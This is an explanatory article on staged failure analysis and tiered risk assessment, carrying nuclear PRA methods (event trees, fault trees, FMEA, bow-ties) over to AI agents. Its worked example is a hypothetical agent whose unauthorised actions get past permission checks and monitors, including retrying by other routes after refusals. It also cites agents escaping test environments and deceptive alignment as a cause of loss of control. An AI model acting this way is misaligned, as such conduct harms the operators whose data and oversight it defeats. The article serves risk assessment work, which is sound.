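# Staged failure analysis and tiered risk assessment for AI systems

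## What it means to divide a failure into stages

In staged failure analysis, engineers divide the path from a first fault to the final harm into successive stages, and work out what could stop the failure at each stage and how often it gets through. In tiered risk assessment, a related practice, analysts group possible outcomes by severity and set a required level of protection for each group. Both have a long history in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and chemicals, where the worst accidents are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency by counting them. AI researchers and developers have since borrowed from both for systems made largely of software, and they disagree about how much of these methods can apply to such systems.

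### The three levels of a nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have taken the division into stages furthest. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often different kinds of accidents will happen and how much harm will follow. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a public introduction from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes three levels of PRA.

A Level 1 PRA covers an accident from the first disturbance to damage in the reactor core. Analysts list the events that could challenge the plant, follow each one through the responses of the plant's systems and operators, and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. A Level 2 PRA starts from that damage. Analysts study how well the containment, the structure that encloses the reactor, withstands the accident, and estimate how often radioactive material escapes and how much.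 A Level 3 PRA starts from those releases and estimates the harm to people and land. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* describes the output of each level as a "conditional input" to the next, so a Level 2 analyst takes core damage as given and works out what follows.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published official targets for the first two levels in the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999). An existing plant should suffer severe core damage less than about once in 10,000 years of operation. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 400 reactors would damage a core every 25 years on average. Good management of severe accidents could make large releases at least ten times rarer than the core damage target, or about one in 100,000 years. For future plants, INSAG thought one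 core damage event in 100,000 years was achievable. According to the IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), reference values differ between states, and some states treat theirs as goals while others treat them as strict limits. For Level 3, the NRC adopted two health objectives in 1986, one for early deaths and one for later deaths from cancer.

The levels also differ in their time scales. INSAG observed in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) that most severe accidents have "a substantial period of time" between the first event and the point when core damage can no longer be prevented. Staff can use that time to diagnose the plant and restore what has failed. A Level 2 PRA estimates the length of the next phase, since it covers the timing of a release as well as its size. Level 3 harms range from short-term injuries to cancers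 decades later, and the NRC uses a span of 50 years in its example.

This division is useful, most obviously because each level has its own barriers and calls for its own expertise. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call the three levels the plant model, containment model and site model. In the plant model, the barriers are cooling systems and trained operators, and the remedies are changes to design and procedures. In the containment model, the analyst needs to understand the physics of a melting core, such as whether the debris can still be cooled, and the remedies include filtered vents and inert gas that keeps hydrogen from burning. The site model depends on wind, rain, population and roads. Its remedies are shelter, evacuation and control of food, and someone can improve an evacuation plan without knowing why the pump failed.

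Separate levels also show which parts of an analysis are most uncertain. The NRC's 2016 fact sheet *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the uncertainties of Level 1 as relatively small, because engineers understand the plant's systems well, and Level 3 as the least precise.

The most fundamental reason to divide an accident into stages, however, is that severe accidents are too rare for their frequency to be measured directly. When INSAG published its targets in 1999, the world's nuclear plants had run for about 8,700 reactor-years, too few to confirm a frequency of one in 10,000, let alone one in 100,000. Dividing the accident partly solves this problem. The IAEA report explains that if a plant has several independent levels of defence, no single system has to be extraordinarily reliable, so each one fails often enough for engineers to observe its failure rate. If there are fewer levels,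 or they are not fully independent, each has to be so reliable that data on its failures will be scarce and highly uncertain. Engineers can therefore use observed failures to estimate the frequency of an accident that has never been observed, but the estimate assumes that those failures are independent.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two American engineers. To analyse a risk, wrote Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

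R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". An accident that kills one person and happens once in ten years has the same product, 0.1 deaths a year, as an accident that kills a thousand people once in 10,000 years, yet few would call the two the same risk. They preferred a curve. The analyst puts the scenarios in order of damage, mildest first, and adds up from the bottom of the list the probabilities of everything at least as bad as scenario i:

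Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N

Plotting these sums against damage shows how likely the harm is to reach any given size. Some gave up defining risk as probability times consequence, but INSAG still used that definition in 1999. The IAEA report acknowledges, however, that with uncertainties this large, it is generally more useful to state the two separately.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency from probability, which people conflate in ordinary speech. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and in principle anyone can measure it. A probability, in their usage, expresses a person's degree of confidence as a number, and frequencies serve only to calibrate it. For example, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. On this view, an analyst may assign a probability to an event that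 has never happened, but whether that probability is credible depends on the evidence behind it.

### The basic terms

The table below gives two examples of each basic term, one from a reactor and one from an AI agent, which is a language model that runs commands and operates other software by itself. In the agent examples, a company has asked the agent to clear out old test data.

| Term | Meaning | In a reactor | In an AI agent |
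|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | The first departure from normal operation, from which an accident could develop | A pipe that carries cooling water to the core breaks | The agent mistakes the live customer database for the test copy and issues a command to delete it |
| Barrier | Anything meant to stop a failure from reaching the next stage | Emergency pumps that send water to the core | A permission check that rejects deletions on live systems |
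| End state | One of the possible outcomes of an initiating event | A damaged core inside an intact containment | A deleted database that staff restore from a backup |
| Severity | How bad an end state is, in a stated unit | Radiation dose to people nearby | Customer records lost for good |
| Frequency | How often something happens, per period or per use | Core damage events per reactor per year | Wrong deletions per 100,000 tasks |

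A barrier may be a device, a program, a procedure or a person. Nuclear engineers often use the word only for four physical layers (the fuel material, the metal cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment), but the wider sense is more useful for software. A stage is the part of a developing failure between one barrier and the next.

One initiating event can lead to several end states. If the permission check rejects the agent's command, the company loses nothing. If someone has given the agent administrator rights, the check lets the command through, but an employee may still refuse to confirm it. If the employee approves it out of habit, the backups determine whether the result is an interruption of some hours or a permanent loss. An event tree diagrams these branches, and analysts assign each branch a probability to calculate how likely each end state is.

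The unit used for frequency affects how reliable a system sounds. Reactors run continuously, so a year is a natural measure. An agent that makes the wrong deletion once in 100,000 tasks will make one about every 100 days if it runs 1,000 tasks a day.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Designers of nuclear plants do not begin with probabilities. They begin with defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have successive levels of protection, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. The IAEA report sets out INSAG's five levels:

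1. Prevent abnormal operation and failures, through conservative design and high quality in construction and operation.
2. Control abnormal operation and detect failures, through control and protection systems and surveillance.
3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for, through engineered safety features and accident procedures.
4. Control severe conditions beyond the design, limiting the accident's progress and its consequences.
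5. Reduce the radiological harm from a significant release, through emergency response outside the plant.

These are levels of protection, and their numbers do not match the three levels of a PRA. Roughly, a Level 1 PRA covers how the first three defences can fail, a Level 2 PRA covers much of the fourth, and a Level 3 PRA covers the fifth. Early versions of the scheme had only three levels. Engineers extended it as they learned from operating experience and severe accidents, including Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

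INSAG calls the independence of the levels "a key element", because a failure at one level should not weaken the next. It also recognises that independence has limits. A fire, flood or earthquake can cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it at the same time, so designers physically separate duplicate safety systems and build them to withstand such events. Independent levels may not be feasible against a sudden rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel, so engineers rely instead on choice of materials, inspection and extra margins of strength. An operator may not run the plant with one level missing on the grounds that the others are still in place.

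The best-known illustration of the same idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defence is like a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and leave a clear path from the hazard to the victim.

How often the holes line up depends on whether the slices share causes of failure. Three barriers that each fail once in 100 demands will all fail together once in a million if their failures are independent. If a shared cause disables all three once in 1,000 demands, the accident becomes about a thousand times more frequent, yet no slice looks any worse when inspected alone. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports that such alignments are distressingly common in medicine. Haste, for example,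 can defeat two barriers at once when a hurried technologist mislabels an X-ray film and a hurried surgeon fails to notice.

The Swiss cheese picture itself is also open to objection. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it as a chain-of-event model, along with an older model that represents an accident as a row of falling dominoes, and argues that a model's assumptions shape the analysis and then its results. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model will look for holes in the slices, and may pay less attention to a system in which every part worked as intended but the parts together caused harm.

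### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known by its report number, WASH-1400, joined these pieces into a method for a whole plant. A committee of specialists under Norman Rasmussen prepared it for the NRC. They started from events that might begin a serious accident in a large light-water reactor, the common type cooled by ordinary water. They used event trees to trace how the accident could unfold, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes, to estimate how often the safety systems would fail. They then followed the sequences through to radioactive releases and deaths, and compared the resulting curves with those for air crashes and dam failures. They estimated the chance of a complete core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, half the limit that INSAG later set for severe core damage. Critics attacked the study heavily, above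 all for understating its uncertainties, but its approach won more support after the accident at Three Mile Island. The committee had rated small losses of coolant as more likely than large ones and had taken account of operators' mistakes, and both played a part in that accident. The NRC later assessed severe accidents at five American plants, and by 2024, according to the IAEA, analysts had carried out Level 1 PRAs for most nuclear plants in the world.

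### Three positions on AI, and four questions

Even in nuclear power, INSAG listed software reliability in 1996 among the things that are hard to assess by probabilistic methods, along with common-cause effects and some kinds of human error. AI systems consist mostly of software, and researchers take three positions on how to assess their risks. Some would estimate risk stage by stage, with a frequency for each initiating event and a probability of failure for each barrier. Others would analyse how people and machines keep a system under control instead of looking for chains of failures. A third group would sort risks into tiers by severity and argue from evidence that the safeguards are good enough, without calculating a probability.

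They differ on whether software fails at a measurable rate, whether software barriers are independent or one flaw can defeat several at once, whether people have time to respond between stages, and whether analysts can make the model complete and others can check it.

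## How fault trees and event trees turn stages into numbers

The four questions are about the inputs to a calculation that needs little more than multiplication and addition. In a hypothetical company, an AI agent carries out a million tasks a year. In 20 of them, it attempts something nobody authorised, such as changing customer records in a live database. Three barriers stand between that attempt and serious harm. A permission check should block the action. If it doesn't, an automatic monitor should detect the action and suspend the agent while the damage is still trivial. If the monitor misses it too, an employee may discover the problem later and limit the damage before it becomes permanent.

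### The event tree

Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The permission check fails on 5 per cent of unauthorised actions, the monitor on 10 per cent of those that reach it, and the employee's late response on 20 per cent of those that the monitor misses. An analyst draws the event tree by starting from the initiating event and splitting the line at each barrier into a success branch and a failure branch. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the end state.

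| End state | Permission check | Monitor | Employee | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Works | Not needed | Not needed | 20 × 0.95 | 19 |
| Stopped early | Fails | Works | Not needed | 20 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stopped late | Fails | Fails | Works | 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Serious harm | Fails | Fails | Fails | 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.02 |

The four frequencies add up to 20 because every unauthorised action ends in one of the four end states. Serious harm happens 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years on average. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding up the frequencies from the worst end state, which here gives a late stop or worse 0.1 times a year and an early stop or worse once a year.

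Like core damage, serious harm is too rare for the company to estimate its frequency by counting cases. The company would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years. It would also have fewer records for each later safeguard. Over the same ten years, the permission check would face about 200 real demands, the monitor about ten and the employee about one. The company could estimate the permission check's reliability from its own logs, but it would have to stage tests to learn much about the employee's response.

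Only the first number in each product, the frequency of the initiating event, has a unit. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011), a technical manual for the NRC's PRA software, distinguishes this frequency, which counts events per unit of time and has no upper limit, from the probabilities that follow, which cannot exceed one. If the company doubles the agent's workload and nothing else changes, the 20 becomes 40 and every end state becomes twice as frequent, while the barriers' probabilities stay the same.

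Three barriers that each work or fail could combine in eight ways, but the tree has only four paths because the monitor isn't needed once the check has blocked an action. Nuclear analysts prune their trees in the same way. Smith and colleagues show an event tree for a reactor that loses its outside electricity supply. The tree covers seven systems, which could work or fail in 128 combinations, but it has only 12 paths. On the ninth path, the reactor protection system works, but the auxiliary feedwater, the high-pressure injection and the pressure relief valves all fail, and the path ends in damage.

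### The fault tree

Analysts use a fault tree to find out why a barrier fails, which an event tree does not show. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual that grew out of an NRC training course, compares the method to Sherlock Holmes reconstructing the events that led to a crime. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The Reactor Safety Study added event trees because the fault trees for a whole plant had grown too large.

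Suppose that the company's permission check can fail in two ways:

- The agent is running with an administrator's credentials, which the check accepts for any action (failure A, probability 0.03).
- The action affects a system that is missing from the list of protected systems (failure B, probability 0.2), and the fallback rule that should refuse anything off the list is inactive (failure C, probability 0.1).

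At the top of the tree the analyst writes the unwanted event, which is that the check lets the action through. Beneath it sits an OR gate, whose output occurs if any one of its inputs occurs. One input is A. The other is an AND gate, whose output occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and its inputs are B and C. If B and C are independent, the probability at the AND gate is their product, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. At the OR gate the analyst adds the two inputs and subtracts the chance that both occur, so as not to count it twice:

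P(check fails) = 0.03 + 0.02 − (0.03 × 0.02) = 0.0494

Rounded, this is the 0.05 in the event tree.

A wrong gate can distort a fault tree's result more than a wrong number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research organisation SaferAI, sketches a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It joins four causes: convincing synthetic media AND a failure of human oversight to detect it OR micro-targeting of persuadable voters OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. Read literally, amplification alone would be enough to destabilise the election. Touzet and colleagues presumably mean that the fakes must be convincing, escape detection and then reach voters by either micro-targeting or amplification. That requires an OR gate joining the two routes, and an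 AND gate joining its output to the first two causes. Every path to the top event then requires three causes instead of one or two.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The permission check has two minimal cut sets, A alone and B with C. A and B together would also defeat the check, but that set is not minimal because A is enough without B. Even before anyone has estimated probabilities, the list shows where one failure defeats the whole barrier.

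To calculate a probability for the whole tree, analysts usually multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add the results:

P(top event) ≈ C₁ + C₂ + … + C_m

Here Cᵢ is the product of the probabilities of the basic failures in cut set i. The formula is called the rare-event approximation because it ignores the chance that two cut sets occur at once. For the permission check it gives 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, slightly above the exact 0.0494. According to Vesely and colleagues, a result below 0.1 is generally within 10 per cent of the true value, and any error is an overestimate.

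The approximation is worse when probabilities are large or when cut sets share a failure. Smith and colleagues give an example in which two cut sets share one failure and have probabilities of 0.07 and 0.04. The sum is 0.11, but the exact probability is 0.096. Their software therefore defaults to the formula 1 − (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)…(1 − C_m), which gives 0.107 here and, unlike the sum, cannot exceed one.

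Analysts can rarely calculate exact answers for a real plant. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. Analysts therefore discard the long or improbable ones. The Reactor Safety Study kept only cut sets of one or two failures when calculating independent failures, and examined longer ones only for shared causes. Vesely and colleagues point out that nobody can then tell how much probability the analysts have discarded.

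The two kinds of tree combine by substitution. Serious harm requires the permission check, the monitor and the employee all to fail, so an AND gate joins them. The whole path has two minimal cut sets. One consists of A, the monitor and the employee, with a probability of 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0006. The other consists of B, C, the monitor and the employee, with a probability of 0.0004. They sum to 0.001, so with 20 unauthorised actions a year the frequency is again 0.02 a year. The NRC's software performs the same operation for every path through a reactor's event tree and removes any cut set that contradicts a success on the same path. For instance, a dead power supply cannot have caused one pump to fail if it would also have stopped another pump that worked.

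### Which basic failure matters most

Once analysts have the cut sets, they can rank the basic failures with an importance measure. The most common is Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the share of the total probability that comes from cut sets containing a given failure. The table applies this measure to the permission check and also shows how often serious harm would happen if each failure never occurred or were always present.

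| Basic failure | Probability | Share of the check's failures | Serious harm a year if it never occurred | Serious harm a year if always present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: administrator's credentials | 0.03 | 60% | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| B: system missing from the list | 0.2 | 40% | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| C: fallback rule inactive | 0.1 | 40% | 0.012 | 0.092 |

A is the least likely of the three failures but matters most because it can cause the top event on its own. A manager looking only at the probabilities would start with the incomplete list. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because B and C are in the same cut set, and fixing either one removes it.

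B and C have the same share, but one is more dangerous to neglect than the other. If the list decayed until it was useless, serious harm would become 2.6 times as frequent. If someone permanently disabled the fallback rule, serious harm would become 4.6 times as frequent, because only the rule protects systems missing from the list. Smith and colleagues call this ratio the risk increase. It is useful for deciding what to guard, while Fussell-Vesely importance is more useful for deciding what to improve.

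The monitor and the employee appear in every cut set for the whole path, so each has a share of 100 per cent. Halving the monitor's failure probability would reduce the frequency of serious harm to 0.01 a year. That is nearly as effective as removing administrator credentials altogether, and may well be easier.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list every way each component can fail and trace each failure up to its effect on the whole system. Vesely and colleagues illustrate the method with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If the system failed only when both amplifiers failed independently, its failure probability would be one in a million. But in 5 per cent of failures an amplifier short-circuits, which always disables the whole system. Another 5 per cent of failures come from 28 rarer modes,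 which Vesely and colleagues conservatively treat as equally serious. In the remaining 90 per cent, the second amplifier keeps working as intended. Each amplifier therefore has a 0.0001 probability of disabling the system alone. The total for both amplifiers is 0.0002, which is 200 times the probability of a double failure.

In the invented company, an FMEA would show that the permission check can refuse a permitted action as well as let a forbidden one through. The fault tree leaves out these wrong refusals. A single wrong refusal only causes a delay, but if they happen often, irritated employees may give the agent an administrator's credentials to get the work done, which is failure A.

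FMEA is much weaker on combinations of failures, because there are soon too many pairs and triples to list in a table. Vesely and colleagues also warn that a team may fill in the form and mistake that for an analysis. An extended version, failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), adds a ranking, and Touzet and colleagues describe how analysts combine scores for severity, likelihood and ease of detection into a single priority number. For many years engineers at NASA preferred such methods to probabilities. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early estimate of the chance of bringing astronauts back from the moon was unacceptably low, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

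Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI. For each failure mode, they list typical causes, detectable signals and engineering controls. The entry closest to the invented company is "unsafe actions". Its causes include ambiguous operating procedures, excess permissions and a mistaken target. Attempts to use credentials or issue destructive commands are warning signals, and the controls include minimal permissions, an independent gate for actions, human confirmation and a way to undo changes.

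They assign each failure mode to one or more of four diagnostic levels:

1. Technical components: the model, its data or its tools produce a wrong prediction, an invented fact or an error.
2. The operational loop: the agent selects the wrong tool, trusts stale memory, retries without limit or fails to stop.
3. Agentic conduct: the agent's actions exceed its authorisation or violate requirements such as privacy and honesty.
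4. Network and governance: agents amplify one another's errors, or the people responsible oversee them badly.

The levels describe where in the system a failure lies, whereas stages describe when it occurs, so the level numbers do not give an order of events. Pan and colleagues cite recent cybersecurity tests in which agents reached real computers. An agent found a route out of the test environment (Level 1), went past the intended boundary (Level 2) and affected real systems without authorisation (Level 3), and the incident exposed weak oversight of the tests (Level 4). The weak oversight must have existed before the agent got out, so Level 4 did not come last. No barrier separates one level from the next, and an analyst cannot multiply probabilities across levels as in an event tree.

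The entries also contain no probabilities. Pan and colleagues note that published incidents do not include how much the systems were used, so they can support a list of causes but not an incident rate. They suggest measuring a system's safety as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. Kaplan and Garrick criticised this formula, and it fits badly with Pan and colleagues' own observation that most agent failures are harmless while some are catastrophic.

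They also describe a failure that would be easy to miss in a list of components. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no component appears to have failed when examined alone.

### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical companies often want a quicker method than a full set of trees, so in the 1990s their engineers developed layers of protection analysis, in which an analyst follows a single cause to a single consequence. The analyst sets a tolerable frequency for the consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that estimate by the failure probability of each barrier that qualifies. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, the plant needs another barrier or a better one. If the invented company tolerates serious harm once in 100 years,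 or 0.01 times a year, its three barriers still allow harm twice as often as that.

The analyst counts a barrier only if it is independent of the cause and of the other barriers, and if someone can test that it works. Otherwise the analyst gives it a failure probability of 1, as if it were absent. An agent's review of its own action before carrying it out would not count, because whatever led the agent to choose the action may well lead it to approve the action.

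The company's monitor would lose its credit if it used the same list of protected systems as the permission check. The estimated rate of serious harm would then be 20 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2 a year, ten times as high as before. If nobody had rehearsed the employee's response either, that would also lose its credit, and the estimate would rise to one a year. This rule is crude, since a monitor that shares part of its information with the check will still catch some actions, but it overestimates the risk rather than underestimating it.

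Tests also matter because failures can stay hidden. A monitor that has crashed looks much like a monitor with nothing to report, and the company may find out only when an unauthorised action gets through. For a standby component of this kind, Smith and colleagues give the average probability of failure on demand as:

q = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the rate at which the component fails unnoticed and T is the time between tests. The approximation holds when λT is small, because a failure then occurs on average about halfway between two tests. If the monitor crashes once in five years and staff test it once a year, λT is 0.2, and the monitor will be down on about one demand in ten. This would account for the 0.1 in the event tree. With monthly tests, the probability would fall below 0.01 and the frequency of serious harm would fall below 0.002 a year.

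The formula covers only failures that a test can reveal. A monitor that runs perfectly but does not recognise a certain kind of action will pass every monthly test. Tests can also reduce protection while they run. Vesely and colleagues describe a system whose hardware has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a month. Staff shut the system down for five minutes each month to test it, and this contributes about a hundred times as much unavailability as the hardware.

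### The bow-tie diagram

In a bow-tie diagram, analysts draw the two kinds of tree on either side of one critical event. A fault tree on the left contains the causes and the barriers that should prevent the event. An event tree on the right contains the consequences and the barriers that should limit them. For the invented company, the critical event could be that an unauthorised action gets past the permission check, which happens 20 × 0.05 = 1 time a year. The left side shows the agent's attempts and the failures A, B and C. The right side shows the monitor and the employee, followed by three end states with frequencies of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 a year.

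Touzet and colleagues outline a bow-tie for a much larger event, the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent. The causes on the left include deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to pursue the goals its developers intended. The preventive barriers include interpretability tools and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. On the right, the agent acquires new resources, and the barriers include internationally coordinated shutdown and a prepared response to incidents.

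They attach no probabilities to any of this. The outline still helps readers see which measures prevent a loss of control and which would help only after it. Turning it into a calculation would take more than data, because it is hard to define one demand on a barrier such as red teaming, which happens before any particular failure begins.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

The figure of 0.02 a year depends on several simplifications, including the assumption that each barrier either works or fails. A monitor that suspends the agent after the agent has altered half the records has only partly worked. An analyst can add a third branch for partial success, but that branch needs its own probability and later branches, so the tree grows quickly.

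The tree also assumes that the barriers act in a fixed order and that each acts only once. An agent that tries again after a refusal may break this assumption. Suppose the agent makes one more attempt by a different route after each of the 19 refusals. The permission check then faces 39 attempts a year instead of 20, and serious harm rises from 0.02 to 0.039 a year, although no barrier has become less reliable. The tree leaves out timing too, so the employee's failure probability of 0.2 is right only if the harm develops slowly enough for a late response to work.

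The calculation also treats the probabilities as known. If each of the three true failure probabilities could be three times higher or lower than its estimate, and all three estimates erred in the same direction, serious harm could happen anywhere between 0.0007 and 0.54 times a year. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so analysts usually give each input a range, draw a random value from each range, repeat the calculation many times and report the spread of the results. Suppose a factor of three either way marks a 90 per cent range for each input, the inputs follow lognormal distributions, and their errors are unrelated. The 90 per cent range for serious harm is then about 0.003 to 0.13 times a year. If analysts have estimated several inputs from the same data, the errors are related. Smith and colleagues let users mark such inputs, and the software then draws the same value for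 all of them.

The last assumption, independence, is easy to overlook. An event tree needs conditional probabilities, so the monitor's 0.1 should be the chance that it misses an action that has already got past the permission check. Such actions may be unusually hard to recognise. If the company measured the 0.1 on ordinary test cases, it has assumed that the check's failure makes no difference to the monitor. A shared cause, such as the similar design of two parallel valves in an example from NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, can also invalidate the assumption. For AI, Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence, since agents that run on the same model tend to fail together.

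According to Vesely and colleagues, when every minimal cut set contains at least two failures, dependence between failures can make the true frequency much higher than the calculated one. They regarded the calculated frequencies in such cases as useful for comparing designs but not as absolute values. The invented company is such a case, because every route to serious harm there requires at least three failures.

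## The case for estimating AI risk stage by stage

Supporters of stage-by-stage estimation accept that their figures for AI will be uncertain. They argue that anyone deciding whether to release an AI system still needs an estimate of likelihood and harm, and that the tests now in common use do not provide one.

### Why a capability score is not a risk

AI developers mostly judge danger by what a model can do. They test it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and many promise stronger safeguards once it reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk, so a benchmark score should be an input to a risk model, not a substitute for its output. Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between a hazard and a risk also applies here. Two models may be equally good at finding software flaws but pose very different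 risks if anyone can download one and only a few vetted security teams can use the other.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, one can be 90 per cent confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A regulator can compare such a figure with a limit. American aviation rules, for instance, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A numerical forecast is also easier to prove wrong than a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage. If analysts predict a tenfold increase and recorded losses barely move, they know they must revise their model.

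Dividing the path to harm into stages also shows where AI makes the most difference. Suppose an attack has four necessary steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The whole attack succeeds about 6.5 per cent of the time. If AI made the first step certain to succeed, the figure would rise only to 7.2 per cent. If AI raised the last step from 0.1 to 0.3, the figure would triple to 19 per cent. The last step is the bottleneck, so evaluators should test for help with it first, and a developer who can suppress only one dangerous ability should choose the one that helps with that step. Defenders, however, can put a barrier wherever it is cheapest, because halving the probability of any one step halves the total.

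### Paté-Cornell on qualitative ratings

Many organisations describe risks in words such as "low" or "severe". In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that such ratings often mix facts with preferences. The probability and size of a loss are questions of fact, even if the answers are uncertain. How much loss someone will accept is a preference, and she thinks it should enter only when that person makes the decision. If a committee calls a risk "moderate", a reader can't tell whether its members thought the accident unlikely or were willing to accept it. A manager with a limited budget also can't tell which of two "moderate" risks to reduce first.

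Her more serious complaint is that qualitative ratings hide dependencies. She gives the example of the "perfect storm" off New England, in which three storms converged and did far more damage than they would have done one after another. An analyst who rated each storm separately would have missed this. In a quantitative analysis, the rule for combining events raises the question directly:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

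In the invented company, 0.5 per cent of unauthorised actions get past both the permission check and the monitor. If the monitor missed 40 per cent of the actions that get past the check, instead of 10 per cent, the figure would be 2 per cent. Rating both barriers "good" would not show this difference.

Paté-Cornell thinks analysts can do this without long accident records. The designers of the first nuclear power plants used data from the reactors in navy submarines. Where no data exist, analysts can ask experts. She would limit experts as far as possible to the parts of a problem they know from experience. This is another reason to divide a risk into stages, since a specialist in email fraud can judge how often employees open a forged invoice without having an opinion on the total risk from AI.

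She accepts qualitative judgement in an emergency, or where the right decision is obvious. Her separation of facts from preferences is harder to maintain than it sounds, however, because before analysts estimate anything, they make choices that partly determine which losses count. For example, the researchers who produced the most detailed AI risk models so far measured all harm from cyberattacks in dollars for simplicity, although they acknowledged that attacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths.

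### PRA for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) write in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can yet assess a neural network the way engineers assess a power grid. An engineer can divide the grid into generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each one fails, and combine the rates, but a neural network has no separate parts with known functions and failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never imagined. Their framework, PRA for AI, therefore starts from aspects of the system instead of components.

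The framework divides aspects into four kinds: capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows about dangerous subjects), affordances (the tools and access it has), and impact domains (the areas of life in which harm could occur). An assessor works through them and asks how each could contribute to harm, alone or together with others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of an expert workshop, points out that the framework covers incompetence as well as competence. For example, an agent could write malicious software because it is good at programming, or break a payment system because it is bad at it.

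The assessor then traces pathways in both directions. Working forward, much as in an event tree, the assessor might start with an agent's access to a hospital's records and ask what could happen if it altered them. Working backward, much as in a fault tree, the assessor might start with patients receiving the wrong drugs and ask what abilities and access an AI system would need to cause that. Each direction can reveal pathways that the other misses.

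Finally, the assessor places each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity. Wisakanto and colleagues consider precise probabilities unjustified for events with no history, so their bands are coarse and may span whole orders of magnitude. According to Murray and colleagues, severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and the two ratings feed into a matrix with ten levels of risk. For likelihood, the framework suggests a short chain:

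P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

If the three probabilities were 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1, their product would be 0.0005, or one in 2,000. It would fall in a band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and would stay there even if one of the three probabilities were half or almost double its estimate. The formula suits deliberate misuse. For an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake, an analyst would have to replace the middle probability with that of the mistake.

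Assessors can use theory as well as test results. To study whether a system could gain access to sensitive information, for example, they may work out possible routes on paper and then test which ones succeed. They record their assumptions with each estimate, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the system.

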